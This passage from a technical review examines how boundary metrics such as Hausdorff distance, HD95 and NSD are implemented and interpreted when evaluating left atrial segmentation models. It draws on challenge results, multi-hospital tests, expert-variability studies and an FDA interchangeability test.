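So far, the calculations have assumed smooth surfaces and a single definition of each metric. In practice, developers compute these metrics with software libraries, whose implementations differ. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined the code of 11 open-source tools. They found negligible numerical differences in Dice across the tools, but larger differences in the boundary metrics.

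Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Some programs calculate the 95th percentile separately in each direction and keep the larger one, as in the formula above. Others pool all the distances before taking the percentile. One program, Plastimatch, takes the average of the two percentiles. For the missing vein, the choice decides whether HD95 registers an error at all:

| How the program combines the two directions | Programs | HD95 for one missing vein |
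|---|---|---|
| Takes the larger percentile | Google DeepMind's tool, pymia, Metrics Reloaded, MONAI | 2.3 mm |
| Averages the two percentiles | Plastimatch | 1.2 mm |
| Pools all the distances first | MedPy, seg-metrics | 0 mm |

The 0 comes from the model's surface, where only the 1.8 cm² patch that closes off the missing vein lies away from the reference. Pooling adds the large, correct remainder of that surface, so the share of the combined surface with any error falls to 3.9%, below the 5% cut-off. These values are for ideal surfaces, and a real program's result would also depend on its voxels.

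Programs also define the surface differently. Most use the outermost layer of voxels in the mask, while Google DeepMind's tool places the surface between the mask and the background. SimpleITK, a widely used image-analysis library, measures from every voxel in the mask rather than extracting a surface. Most voxels in a good atrial mask overlap with the reference and contribute a distance of zero, which lowers the average. On a fine grid, this method would give the valve error an average distance of about 0.06 mm, compared with 0.5 mm between the surfaces.

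Another difference is whether the program takes account of area. A surface made of voxels has its points unevenly spaced, particularly when the voxels are long and thin. Google DeepMind's tool weights each point by the area it represents, but MONAI and Metrics Reloaded simply count points. (MONAI is a popular medical-imaging library, and Metrics Reloaded is the software that accompanies guidelines on metric choice from Reinke's consortium.)

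To find out how much this matters, Podobnik and Vrtovec ran the tools on 1,559 pairs of three-dimensional masks. In each pair, two clinical experts had outlined the same organ in the head or neck. The researchers resampled the masks to several voxel sizes and used Google DeepMind's tool as the yardstick. One of their grids had voxels of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.0 mm, which is close to the shape of the voxels in the Utah atrial scans. On that grid:

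| Metric and program | Largest shortfall against the yardstick | Largest excess | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD95, Plastimatch | 111 mm | 2.2 mm | −1.67 mm |
| HD95, MedPy | 16.2 mm | 2.0 mm | −0.43 mm |
| HD95, MONAI and Metrics Reloaded | 4.5 mm | 8.0 mm | +0.42 mm |
| NSD at 2 mm, MONAI and Metrics Reloaded | 19.2 points | 7.0 points | −3.5 points |

(The points in the last row are percentage points.) The largest differences are rare, and the means are much smaller but still large enough to matter when developers compare models. Podobnik and Vrtovec say that researchers often treat an improvement of 0.3 mm in the average surface distance as meaningful. They also found statistically significant differences between most pairs of tools, so a developer could report a significant improvement on the same masks just by changing the software.

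HD is the exception, since a maximum does not depend on how densely the points lie. Nearly all the tools agreed on it to within a few hundredths of a millimetre on average. MISeval, the outlier, treats every voxel as a 1 mm cube whatever its real size, and its HD was wrong by up to 123 mm on the same grid. A similar bug in Metrics Reloaded made its Boundary IoU results valid only for 1 mm voxels.

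Podobnik and Vrtovec then wrote their own program, *MeshMetrics*. It turns each mask into a mesh of triangles, measures the distance from the centre of each triangle to the other mesh, and weights each distance by the triangle's area. They compared two existing tools with it on the same head and neck masks. For HD95 on the 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.0 mm grid, Google DeepMind's tool differed from MeshMetrics by at most 1.3 mm, while Metrics Reloaded ranged from 5.3 mm below it to 8.6 mm above. Because the reference is the developers' own program, these figures measure disagreement, and only indirectly error. The mathematical argument for trusting the mesh is that its result approaches the true value for a continuous surface as the triangles get smaller, whereas a result based on counting voxel points generally does not.

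Boundary metrics can still be useful for the atrium, but an HD95 of 4 mm in one paper and 5 mm in another may not reflect any difference between the models. *MeshMetrics* notes that papers frequently omit which program they used to compute the distance, so readers often cannot check.

### When there is no surface to measure

If the model returns an empty mask, the boundary distance is undefined. Podobnik and Vrtovec recommend treating HD as infinite in this case and NSD as 0. The tools they tested returned infinity, an error message, a very large integer or "not a number". The worst result for an evaluation came from seg-metrics, which returned an HD of 0 mm, the perfect score, when only one mask was empty.

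Even the recommended answer causes trouble when averaging over patients. Suppose a model has an HD of 5 mm in 95 patients and returns no mask in another five. The mean is infinite if the five count, and 5 mm if the developer drops them. A common workaround is to assign the missing masks a penalty distance. The mean is then 7.25 mm with a penalty of 50 mm and 19.75 mm with a penalty of 300 mm, so it depends mainly on the penalty the developer chose. NSD avoids this problem because its worst value is 0, so the five failures would lower the mean by 5%.

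The same applies to a vein that developers score as a separate structure. If the model never labels the vein, its HD is infinite or missing, whereas the HD for the whole atrium is 10 mm.

### One stray voxel

The usual complaint about HD is that a single voxel can determine it. If an atrial mask is perfect except for one stray Utah voxel 40 mm from the chamber, HD is 40 mm, even though the voxel's volume is about 0.001 mL and Dice stays above 0.99999. The stray voxel can also be in the reference, and Reinke and colleagues show how one wrongly annotated pixel can ruin the HD of a small structure. This sensitivity to single points also helps explain why changing the expert who annotated the reference altered competition rankings far more often with HD than with Dice.

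HD95 is the standard remedy, and it works for a stray voxel. But it discards small regions of error whatever their cause, which is a problem for the atrium. A trivial speck of noise and a missed vein that could change an ablation plan can both occupy less than 5% of the surface and give an HD95 of 0.

For atrial masks, it seems better to remove the noise directly, by deleting every piece that is not connected to the main chamber, and then calculate the ordinary HD. The test is fair only if the clinical software does the same clean-up, since otherwise the cardiologist would get the stray pieces that the evaluation had removed. The clean-up would not remove a thin spike attached to the wall, and someone would still have to look at the cases with the largest HD to find out what had gone wrong, though this is worth doing anyway.

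### The choice of tolerance

NSD has no such problem with stray voxels, but its value depends on the tolerance. The atrial errors show how strongly:

| Error in a 100 mL atrium | NSD at 0.5 mm | NSD at 2 mm | NSD at 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole boundary 1 mm too far in | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valve plane 5 mm too far in | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One vein stub missing | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

At a tolerance of 0.5 mm, the worst error is the 1 mm shift of the whole boundary. At 2 mm it is the valve plane, and at 5 mm it is the missing vein. A developer who picked the tolerance after seeing the results could make any of the three models rank last.

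This is a reason to fix the tolerance in advance and justify it, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* suggests basing it on how closely experts agree. It is hardly a reason to prefer Dice, which also gives a weight to each millimetre of error, but one that depends on the organ's size and shape rather than on a person's decision. The NSD tolerance is at least explicit, so a reader can disagree with it.

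The scan's resolution limits the choice of tolerance. Only certain distances are possible on a voxel grid, so NSD jumps in steps as the tolerance increases. *MeshMetrics* reports that tolerances in medical imaging are typically 1 to 3 mm, often about the size of a voxel. With 2 mm cubes, the smallest distance other than zero is 2 mm. At that tolerance, the tool from Google DeepMind, the group that originated NSD, differed from *MeshMetrics* by as much as 18.6 percentage points. The steps become small only once the tolerance is several times the voxel size. For 2 mm voxels that might mean a tolerance of 6 mm, at which a valve plane 5 mm out of place would count as perfect.

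A 2 mm tolerance is also stricter between slices than within them, because the Utah voxels are longer in that direction. Within a slice, a boundary can be off by three voxels (1.875 mm) and still pass, but between slices an error of one voxel (2.5 mm) fails. The score for the valve plane would therefore depend partly on the atrium's orientation relative to the slices.

### A distance without a place

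Even with a better program and a sensible tolerance, the main problem would remain, because the boundary metrics give a square centimetre of atrial roof the same weight as a square centimetre of valve plane. If the 10 cm² patch of surface that is 5 mm out of place were on the smooth roof instead of at the valve, Dice, HD, HD95, the average surface distance and NSD would all stay essentially the same.

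A surface-based metric gives the missing vein stub and the misplaced valve plane two or three times the weight they have in Dice. The stub is under 2% of the atrium's volume but 6% of its surface, and the misplaced plane affects 5% of the volume but about 10% of the surface. These regions are still a small share of the surface, so a model that put the valve plane 5 mm out in every patient would have an average NSD of 0.90 if it traced everything else well. A reader could not tell from that average that the same tenth of the surface was wrong every time.

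HD comes closest to repairing the fault because it does not average away a local error. But it does not show where the error is. An HD of 10 mm could mean that the model missed a vein, or that it followed a vein 10 mm further than the expert did, which may only reflect a different convention about where to cut the vein.

The same formulas give a much clearer result when the program applies them to one region at a time. Every point on the reference's valve plane is 5 mm from the model's surface, so the share within 2 mm is 0 for that region instead of 0.90. On the missing vein's stub, about 15% of the surface is within 2 mm, compared with 97% for the whole atrium. These measurements require a reference that labels the valve plane and the veins separately, which an ordinary atrial mask does not do. Gunawardhana's model, for example, has no labels for the valve planes or the ostia.

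## Where do left atrial models go wrong, and do the benchmarks show it?

Researchers who inspect their models' masks keep finding the errors at the mitral valve and the pulmonary veins. The first public contest for left atrial segmentation, in 2013, used a reference that marked the valve plane and the veins separately. The larger 2018 contest did not mark them separately and scored the atrium as a whole. Most models published since then also report scores for the whole atrium.

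### The 2013 challenge

Tobon-Gomez and colleagues ran the 2013 challenge on 30 CT and 30 MRI scans. Entrants had to segment the body of the atrium, the start of the appendage and the first part of each pulmonary vein. Before scoring, the organisers clipped the masks at the reference's mitral valve plane and 10 mm along each vein to limit the effect of differing conventions. Entrants knew in advance that their scores would not drop if a mask leaked into the left ventricle or followed a vein too far.

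Clipping removes excess volume but cannot restore missing volume. In the 100 mL example atrium, clipping raises Dice from 0.976 to 1.00 when the valve plane is 5 mm too far towards the ventricle, but leaves it at 0.974 when the plane is 5 mm too far into the atrium.

The organisers also scored the body and the veins separately, which makes a missing vein much easier to detect. If the example atrium has four equal vein stubs and a model misses one, Dice is 0.991 for the whole atrium but 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.857 for the veins alone. The separate body score helps much less in detecting a misplaced valve plane. If the plane is 5 mm too far into the atrium, the body's Dice is 0.972, almost the same as the whole atrium's.

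According to Xiong and colleagues, the best of the nine entrants combined statistical or atlas-based models with region growing. An atlas-based method fits expert-labelled scans to the new one. Region growing starts from a point in the blood and keeps adding neighbouring voxels of similar brightness. Its most likely error is to spread through the open mitral valve into the ventricle, because the blood is continuous there. The clipping kept that error from lowering the score.

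Hosseinabadi and Sharifi (2025) used the 2013 scans in *Left Atrial Segmentation with nnU-Net Using MRI*, which puts the original entrants' Dice scores at 84% to 90%. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures its own network for each dataset, on 20 of the MRI scans and reached an average Dice score of 93.5%, with an HD95 of 3.2 mm. They tested it on ten scans, or six according to another passage in the paper. They describe no clipping step, so their score may not be comparable with those from 2013. They also write that the model outlines the vein inlets with "near-expert precision", but they support this with example images and give no score for the veins.

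### The 2018 ranking

The 2018 challenge used one label for the whole left atrial cavity and ranked entries by Dice alone. Xiong and colleagues later analysed 17 of the 27 entries with other measures, including the atrium's front-to-back diameter and volume, which cardiologists use.

The main types of method ranked in the same order by Dice as by accuracy on those clinical measures. The five teams that used two 3D networks in sequence, one to find the atrium and one to outline it, had the highest average Dice and the smallest errors, 2.7% for diameter and 4.5% for volume. The three teams that used a single 3D network had the lowest average Dice of the neural-network entries and the largest errors, 4.3% for diameter and 6.2% for volume. The seven teams that worked slice by slice fell in between on every measure.

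The Hausdorff distance gave a different order:

| Team | Dice | Place by Dice (of 17) | Hausdorff distance | Place by Hausdorff distance | Average surface distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia | 93.2% | 1 | 8.9 mm | 5 | 0.7 mm |
| Huang | 93.1% | 2 | 8.5 mm | 1 | 0.8 mm |
| Liu | 90.3% | 11 | 8.7 mm | 4 | 1.3 mm |
| Preetha | 88.7% | 14 | 8.6 mm | 2 | 2.6 mm |
| Savioli | 85.1% | 17 | 14.7 mm | 17 | 1.6 mm |

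The winning masks were typically off by nearly 9 mm at their worst point, although their average surface distance was under 1 mm. Xiong and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to the Hausdorff distance measuring only the most extreme error.

The formula printed in their paper may be another reason. It measures distance in only one direction, from the reference to the model's mask. A model that draws too much scores well on it, because every point of the reference lies inside or close to the model's mask. Preetha's entry fits this description. It found 94.9% of the reference's voxels, more than any other entry, but had the worst average surface distance. If the organisers calculated the distance as printed, a leak into the ventricle added nothing to it, much as in 2013.

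A later comparison avoids this problem. In *Usformer*, Lin, López-Tapia and colleagues (2024) ran their own small network and nnU-Net on the 2018 test scans and measured the Hausdorff distance in both directions. Both models had an average Dice of 93.1%, but their average Hausdorff distances were 7.2 mm and 9.1 mm. These distances varied widely between patients, with standard deviations of 3.3 mm and 4.4 mm.

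### Errors at the valve and the veins

Xiong and colleagues looked at the winner's masks slice by slice and found the worst results at the top and bottom of the atrium, where the slices cut through the pulmonary veins and the mitral valve. They published the profile of one scan, whose overall Dice was 92.6%. They attribute the valve errors to the lack of a clear landmark between the atrium and the ventricle, which leads experts to draw a flat plane that is hard for a network to reproduce. The veins are small and vary greatly in shape.

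A low Dice score on a slice is weaker evidence of a poor outline than it seems, because the same boundary error lowers Dice more when the area is small. If a model draws a circle's edge 1 mm too far in, Dice is 0.96 for a circle 58 mm across, about the width of the example atrium, and 0.86 for one 15 mm across, about the width of a vein. The end slices would therefore score worse even if the model's boundary error were the same on every slice.

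Lin and colleagues provide better evidence, because they coloured the atrial surface by its distance in millimetres from the reference. In the best, median and worst cases from two datasets, the main errors were again at the valve and the veins. At the valve, the experts drew a flat end and the network predicted a rounded one. In the example atrium, a 5 mm bulge over the 10 cm² valve opening would add about 2.6 mL and give a Dice of 0.987. At the veins, Lin and colleagues suspect that the experts cut the veins at varying lengths and that this confused the network. Their protocol set a maximum length of 10 mm but no minimum.

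Other teams describe similar errors:

- On, Galazis and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage nnU-Net for Automatic Multi-class Bi-Atrial Segmentation from LGE-MRIs*, an entry to a 2024 challenge covering both atria, found misplaced boundaries at the mitral valve and veins that the model had cut short or followed too far.
- Gunawardhana and colleagues list leaks and missing boundaries around the veins, shifted valve planes and breaks in the wall around the openings.
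- *Progressive Learning with Anatomical Priors for Reliable Left Atrial Scar Segmentation* (2026) reports that its model struggled in "thin and complex connection areas".
- Hansen and colleagues, whose appendage model went most wrong at the ostium, report Dice scores from 81.5% to 92.1% on their ten CT scans.

These teams used different networks and scans from several hospitals, so their agreement is fairly convincing. But most drew their conclusions from a few illustrated cases. None compared the average error at the valve with the average error along the wall, so we know roughly where the models fail but not how often or by how much.

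### Stray pieces and detached veins

Some large errors are unrelated to where the atrium ends. On and colleagues report a mean HD95 of 3.9 mm for the left atrium, with a standard deviation of 6.7 mm. Since a distance can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests most patients had small errors and a few had very large ones. The right atrium had a slightly higher mean, 4.4 mm, but a standard deviation of only 1.7 mm.

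On's team adjusted the contrast of each scan before segmentation, then kept only the largest connected piece of each mask and filled its holes. Together these steps raised the left atrium's Dice by 0.8% and cut its HD95 by 33%. A developer who looked only at Dice might have decided they weren't worth adding.

Clean-up can also delete parts of the pulmonary veins. TotalSegmentator, a popular program that outlines 117 structures on CT, often leaves a gap between these veins and the atrium, according to Hansen and colleagues. A 1 mm gap across a vein 15 mm wide has a volume of about 0.2 mL and would leave Dice at 0.999 in the example atrium. But a clean-up step that kept only the largest connected piece would then delete the whole vein beyond the gap.

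Hansen's team closed the gaps with a rule-based program that adds any voxel within 7 mm of both the atrium and a vein if it is about as bright as the blood in them. The program then deletes only pieces of 10,000 voxels or fewer, so it can remove specks without removing a detached vein.

### The same model at other hospitals

All these difficulties arise when a model meets scans much like those it learned from. Gunawardhana and colleagues also tested their Utah-trained model on scans from elsewhere, 11 from Waikato Hospital in New Zealand and 10 from Kobe University Hospital in Japan, without any further training. Their best version gave these results for the left atrium:

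| Test scans | Cavity Dice | Cavity average surface distance | Cavity HD95 | Wall Dice | Wall average surface distance | Wall HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (20) | 0.923 | 0.7 mm | 2.7 mm | 0.620 | 0.7 mm | 3.1 mm |
| Waikato (11) | 0.870 | 2.0 mm | 9.9 mm | 0.561 | 1.2 mm | 5.3 mm |
| Kobe (10) | 0.902 | 1.6 mm | 6.0 mm | 0.521 | 2.3 mm | 11.3 mm |

At Utah, the model's error in millimetres was about the same for the wall as for the cavity, although Dice was 0.30 lower for the wall. Its Dice is lower mostly because it is thin, but an error of 0.7 mm is still serious for anyone measuring fibrosis there.

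Gunawardhana's team concludes that cavity segmentation transfers between hospitals more consistently than wall segmentation. For the left atrium, this is true at Kobe but not at Waikato. At Waikato, Dice fell by about the same amount for the cavity (0.053) and the wall (0.059), but the average surface distance rose by 1.3 mm for the cavity and only 0.5 mm for the wall. The cavity's HD95 nearly quadrupled, which a reader would probably not guess from seeing only its Dice fall from 0.92 to 0.87.

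Many of the largest cavity errors at Waikato may be at the valve plane, where there is no wall. Along the muscle, the edge of the cavity is also the inner surface of the wall, so an error there would affect both structures. Errors at the valve would therefore help explain why the HD95 was 9.9 mm for the cavity and 5.3 mm for the wall. The cavity had a higher HD95 than the wall at Waikato in 32 of the 33 configurations the team tested, which covered its own and other groups' networks. This evidence is indirect, because stray pieces of cavity could produce the same pattern and nobody scored the valve plane itself.

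In the same 11 patients, the same model had nearly the same Dice for the right atrial cavity (0.867) as for the left (0.870), but its HD95 was 4.0 mm on the right and 9.9 mm on the left.

The reason for the poor left atrial results at Waikato is unclear. The scans have the same voxel size as Utah's, and the team's statistical comparison found them more similar to Utah's than Kobe's were. The initial cropping step did not cause the problem either, since the box contained both atria completely in all 41 test scans. The reference masks may follow a slightly different convention at the openings, but this can't be checked with only one consensus mask per scan.

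### Similar scores at home, different failures away

The results at Kobe show how little a good score at one hospital can reveal about the next. These three models were practically indistinguishable at Utah:

| Model | Utah Dice | Utah HD95 | Kobe Dice | Kobe HD95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Mamba, slice by slice | 0.920 | 2.9 mm | 0.878 | 7.6 mm |
| nnU-Net, two 3D networks in sequence | 0.920 | 2.8 mm | 0.871 | 23.2 mm |
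| U-Mamba, whole volume at once | 0.921 | 2.8 mm | 0.704 | 24.4 mm |

(All figures are for the left atrial cavity. The U-Mamba models are the version with Mamba layers throughout the encoder, and the nnU-Net model is the version with a residual encoder.)

At Kobe, the first two models differ by only 0.007 in Dice, but one has three times the HD95 of the other. The nnU-Net model had the lowest HD95 of any configuration for the left atrial wall, 6.4 mm, so its largest cavity errors were probably away from the wall, perhaps in a leak through an opening or a stray piece elsewhere in the chest. With only ten patients, two or three very bad masks could account for its mean cavity HD95 of 23 mm, but the published averages don't show whether they did.

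The third model scored as well as the other two on both Dice and distance at Utah, but its Dice fell by more than 0.2 at Kobe, a drop that neither measure had predicted. Gunawardhana and colleagues suggest that several of the 3D networks were sensitive to the spacing between slices, which is 1.2 mm at Kobe and 2.5 mm at Utah. Across all 33 configurations, Dice for the left atrial cavity ranged from 0.902 to 0.923 at Utah and from 0.704 to 0.902 at Kobe.

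The team also compared the atrial volumes and diameters from its best model's masks with those from the references:

| Test scans | Mean volume error | Mean diameter error | Correlation of volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 7.1 mL (8.3%) | 3.9 mm | 0.947 |
| Waikato | 9.1 mL (8.6%) | 6.3 mm | 0.984 |
| Kobe | 9.2 mL (9.9%) | 8.1 mm | 0.913 |

The percentage volume error hardly changed from Utah to Waikato, even though the boundary error (HD95) rose from 2.7 mm to 9.9 mm. But the signed volume errors averaged −6.0 mL at Waikato and only −1.2 mL at Utah, so the errors at Waikato were more consistently in one direction. The correlation was highest at Waikato, but this does not rule out a bias, because correlation measures whether two sets of volumes rise and fall together, not whether they are equal.

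The volume error at Utah was also nearly twice the 4.5% error of the best group in the 2018 challenge, although the Dice scores were close. The two studies used different test scans, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to measure volume directly when volume matters.

Gunawardhana's team describes the external results as preliminary because the groups were small. For the Kobe cavity, the 95% confidence interval for Dice runs from 0.851 to 0.953. The team also says the model should serve as a benchmark and an aid to experts, not as a clinically validated system.

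### Scoring the veins separately

Nair, Winterfield and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of a Deep Learning Model in Intracardiac Echocardiography*, did report a separate score for each pulmonary vein. Intracardiac echocardiography is ultrasound from a probe on a catheter inside the heart, which cardiologists use to guide ablation. The team collected 5,496 short recordings from 249 procedures, and experts traced the structures on individual frames. The model's median scores were:

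| Structure | Dice (middle half of results) | HD95 |
|---|---|---|
| Left atrium | 0.937 (0.906–0.954) | 1.2 mm |
| Left superior pulmonary vein | 0.752 (0.625–0.831) | 1.5 mm |
| Left inferior pulmonary vein | 0.766 (0.666–0.829) | 1.6 mm |
| Right superior pulmonary vein | 0.795 (0.701–0.855) | 1.4 mm |
| Right inferior pulmonary vein | 0.807 (0.729–0.861) | 1.3 mm |
| Left atrial appendage | 0.785 (0.659–0.852) | 1.8 mm |
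| Mitral valve | 0.722 (0.650–0.792) | 1.6 mm |
| Left ventricle | 0.822 (0.762–0.873) | 3.3 mm |

The veins score far worse than the chamber on Dice but only 0.1 to 0.4 mm worse on distance. Much of the gap in Dice must come from the veins' smaller size, as it does with the end slices of an MRI scan. The left ventricle, by contrast, has a higher Dice than any of the veins but more than twice their HD95.

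An error of 1.5 mm is still a tenth of the width of a 15 mm vein, and the medians don't show how poor the worst results were. For the left superior vein, a quarter of the results had a Dice below 0.625, and a quarter had an HD95 above 2.7 mm. Nair and colleagues call the performance on the smaller structures "acceptable" but don't say what score would have been unacceptable.

There are also reasons to expect worse results in practice. The team tested the model on the same patients it had used to tune the model and decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the scores. The team also left out recordings with a catheter in view, although catheters are often in view during an ablation. All the images came from the probes of one manufacturer, Abbott, which funded the study. Several of the researchers work for Abbott or for iCardio.ai, whose platform the experts used for labelling.

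The results also don't carry over directly to MRI or CT. Each score is for a 2D frame that an operator had aimed at the structure, so it doesn't measure whether the model would find every vein in a whole atrium. The mitral valve score is for the valve as it appears in the frame, not for a plane that closes off the atrium.

### What recent papers report

Six of the studies discussed here date from 2025 or 2026. They are too few, and too unsystematic a selection, to give a rate for the whole field, but they do show what a reader of such papers is likely to find:

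| Study | Structures scored | Tested on | Distance measures | Separate vein score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On and colleagues | Both atria and their wall, MRI | 70 scans, by cross-validation | HD95 | No |
| Hosseinabadi and Sharifi | Left atrium, MRI | 10 scans | HD95, average surface distance | No |
| Hansen and colleagues | Appendage, CT | 10 scans | None | No |
| *Progressive Learning with Anatomical Priors for Reliable Left Atrial Scar Segmentation* | Left atrium and scar, MRI | 12 scans | Hausdorff distance, average surface distance | No |
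| Gunawardhana and colleagues | Both atria and their walls, MRI | 41 scans | HD95, average surface distance | No |
| Nair and colleagues | 12 structures, ultrasound | About 50 patients | HD95 | Yes |

Only one of the six papers relies on Dice alone, as the 2018 challenge did. However, the papers' scores still don't show where the errors are. Five of the six give no score for the veins, and none measures how far the mitral valve plane is from where the expert put it. Four of those five mention errors at the valve, the veins, the appendage's ostium or other connections, but only in the text and figures.

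## Do experts agree on where the boundary is?

A developer could defend a score that gives the valve and the veins little weight. If two experts place the mitral valve plane 5 mm apart on the same scan, a model that matches one expert exactly will be 5 mm off by the other's reference, and nobody can tell from the scan which expert is right. A score that weighted these regions heavily would then mostly reward models for learning a particular expert's habits. The strength of this defense depends on how much experts differ in these regions, which several teams have measured.

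### Two readings of the same scan

In *Fully Automatic Atrial Fibrosis Assessment Using a Multilabel Convolutional Neural Network* (Razeghi, Sim and colleagues, 2020), four clinicians segmented 60 atrial MRI scans, with two independent readings per scan. The average Dice score between the two readings was 0.85 for the blood pool, 0.65 for the mitral valve region, and 0.40 for the veins and appendage, which shared a label.

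Part of the drop comes from the small size of these regions. Two 10 mm labels on the same vein have a Dice of 0.40 if one sits 6 mm further along than the other. The clinicians may therefore have seen the same veins and disagreed by several millimetres about where each one began. Razeghi's team blames the lack of clear landmarks there. The team had already tried to make the cuts reproducible. An algorithm located the vein boundaries, and for the valve opening, the reader marked three points on the rim and the software generated a sphere from them.

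The team's neural network scored higher on all three labels than the clinicians did against each other. This is less impressive because a fifth clinician had annotated 147 of the study's 207 scans alone, so that person's masks probably dominated both the training and the test data. A network can match the conventions of the person whose masks it learned from more closely than another doctor would. The objection therefore applies to whole-atrium Dice too, since a very high score may partly reflect how well the model has copied where one annotator drew the boundaries.

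Experts agreed more closely on CT. In *Segmenting computed tomograms for cardiac ablation using machine learning* (2023), Feng, Deb and colleagues had three experts independently outline the atrium, along with the main vein branches and the appendage, in 42 patients due for ablation. The median Dice was 0.944 between experts and 0.939 between the model and the experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in a separate group of 100 patients, the masks shown as examples of middling and lower accuracy differed slightly from the expert's at the valve plane. The rule-based program that had prepared the model's training masks also failed on 6 of the 34 patients with unusual anatomy, mostly because of missing veins or branches.

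The 2018 challenge published no figure for expert disagreement, so *AtrialJSQnet* (2020), a paper on another atrial model, had a second expert redraw the atrium in twelve cases. On average, the model was about as accurate as the second expert, but its main errors were still at the pulmonary veins.

### One procedure, five operators

The most direct evidence on the cuts comes from *Evaluation of an open-source pipeline to create patient-specific left atrial models*. Five operators (the software's developer, an experienced user and three novices) built 100 atrial models from the MRI scans of 50 patients. For 30 patients, two operators each built a model, and for the other 20, one operator built both. All five operators had training videos and a written procedure.

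A neural network drew the initial outline, and the operators corrected the labels. They then opened the surface at the valve and at the end of each vein by choosing the centre and radius of a sphere to cut with. Because they all started from the network's outline, the study is weak evidence of how closely people would agree along the wall if they traced it themselves, but much better evidence of how differently they place the cuts.

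The mean and median distances between two versions of the same atrium were within 1 to 2 mm, on scans with 1 mm voxels, but the Hausdorff distance averaged 9.5 mm and reached 29.9 mm. In the body of the atrium, the differences came mainly from how operators clipped the mitral valve, especially when they did so without the network's valve label. The left pulmonary veins had the largest average distances, because operators disagreed about where a vein starts and where to clip it. Operators repeating a case differed much less from their own earlier attempt than from each other, which suggests that each had fairly consistent habits.

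The network that won the 2018 challenge made errors of similar size, typically about 9 mm at its worst point. The comparison is rough because the scans and methods were different, but two people following the same written procedure can evidently differ about as much as that network differed from its reference. A Hausdorff distance of 9 mm is therefore not enough to show that a model has failed.

The operators' fibrosis measurements agreed well despite the differences in shape. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between operators, which measures agreement relative to the spread between patients, was 0.909, where 1 is perfect. However, the team states that all its comparisons except shape used only points where the two surfaces lay within 1 mm of each other. That would exclude the areas around the valve and veins where the operators disagreed most.

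### Scoring a model against people

If experts differ, a developer can compare the model with several of them and require only as much agreement as they reach among themselves. van Ginneken, Heimann and Styner (2007) tried an early version of this in *3D Segmentation in the Clinic*, a competition to outline the liver on CT and the caudate nucleus, a deep brain structure, on MRI. For each of five metrics, a perfect liver mask earned 100 points and an error typical of a human observer earned 75. The score fell in a straight line between them and beyond:

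Score = 100 − 25 × (model's error / human observer's error), with a minimum of 0

The human observer for the liver was a medical student who had never segmented a liver and did not know the protocol. The student's largest surface error averaged 19 mm and earned 75 points, so a model with the same error also earned 75 on that metric. If the model's mask was otherwise nearly perfect, its average over the five metrics would be about 95. For the caudate, the organisers used trained operators and set the human level at 90 points. They warned that "comparable to human performance" was only a rough interpretation of either score.

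Later methods stopped using a single reference. *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, an eye-imaging study, treats a program as equal to a group of experts if it agrees with each of them at least as often as they agree with one another.

Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, have turned this idea into a statistical test for segmentation. Hu, Sahiner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device*. They use 1 − Dice as the dissimilarity between two masks and define:

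δ = mean dissimilarity between the device and each expert − mean dissimilarity between pairs of experts

The program calculates δ for each patient and averages the results. A positive δ means the device differs from the experts more than they differ from each other. If the whole 95% confidence interval lies above zero, the device agrees with the experts significantly less than they agree with each other. If the interval includes zero, the test has found no significant difference, but Hu and colleagues stress that this does not prove the device and the experts are the same.

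The method was tested on 124 lung nodules that four radiologists had outlined. The mean Dice was 0.762 between radiologists and 0.690 between a neural network and the radiologists. This gives δ = (1 − 0.690) − (1 − 0.762) = 0.072, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.086, so the network was not interchangeable with the panel.

Hu's team also checked the test in two simulations. In one, they drew Dice scores from chosen distributions, with 400 images and two or three experts in each dataset. When the device and the experts had the same mean Dice, the test wrongly reported a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. When the device's mean was at least 0.05 lower than the experts', the test almost always detected the difference.

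The other simulation stretched, shifted and roughened circles to imitate annotators with different habits. The test raised false alarms about 7% of the time. It also missed 7% of real differences in habit on average, but this rate varied widely between settings because two habits can produce different outlines with nearly the same Dice. One such pair of settings had mean Dice scores of 0.88 and 0.87.

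The same team extended the test to the Hausdorff distance in *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (2026). In some simulations, the test often missed a difference with one metric but did better with the other, so Hu, Sahiner and colleagues suggest using both. They think the settings with the most misses are unlikely to matter in practice because the Dice difference was only about 0.01. That standard is too lenient for the atrium, since leaving out an entire pulmonary vein lowers Dice by 0.009 in the 100 mL example.

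In May 2026 the FDA released the Dice version as a tool called SegAgree, in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*. The agency intends it mainly for borderline results, which are hard to interpret without accepted cut-offs for Dice. The tool takes a table of Dice scores, not the masks, so it cannot show where the errors are.

### A missing vein that passes the test

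Suppose three experts, A, B and C, outline the example atrium and agree on everything except the valve plane. A places it 5 mm further into the atrium than B, and C places it 5 mm further towards the ventricle. With a valve opening of 10 cm², their masks measure 95, 100 and 105 mL. The model places the plane where B does but leaves out a vein stub that all three experts drew, so its mask measures 98.2 mL.

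| Pair | Dice | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.974 | 5 mm |
| B and C | 0.976 | 5 mm |
| A and C | 0.950 | 10 mm |
| Mean between experts | 0.967 | 6.7 mm |
| Model and A | 0.965 | 10 mm |
| Model and B | 0.991 | 10 mm |
| Model and C | 0.967 | 10 mm |
| Mean between model and experts | 0.974 | 10 mm |

With Dice, δ = (1 − 0.974) − (1 − 0.967) = −0.007, so the model appears to agree with the experts better than they agree with each other, even though it missed a vein that all of them included. This happens because the model places the valve plane between the experts' planes, and it gains more overlap there than it loses by missing the vein.

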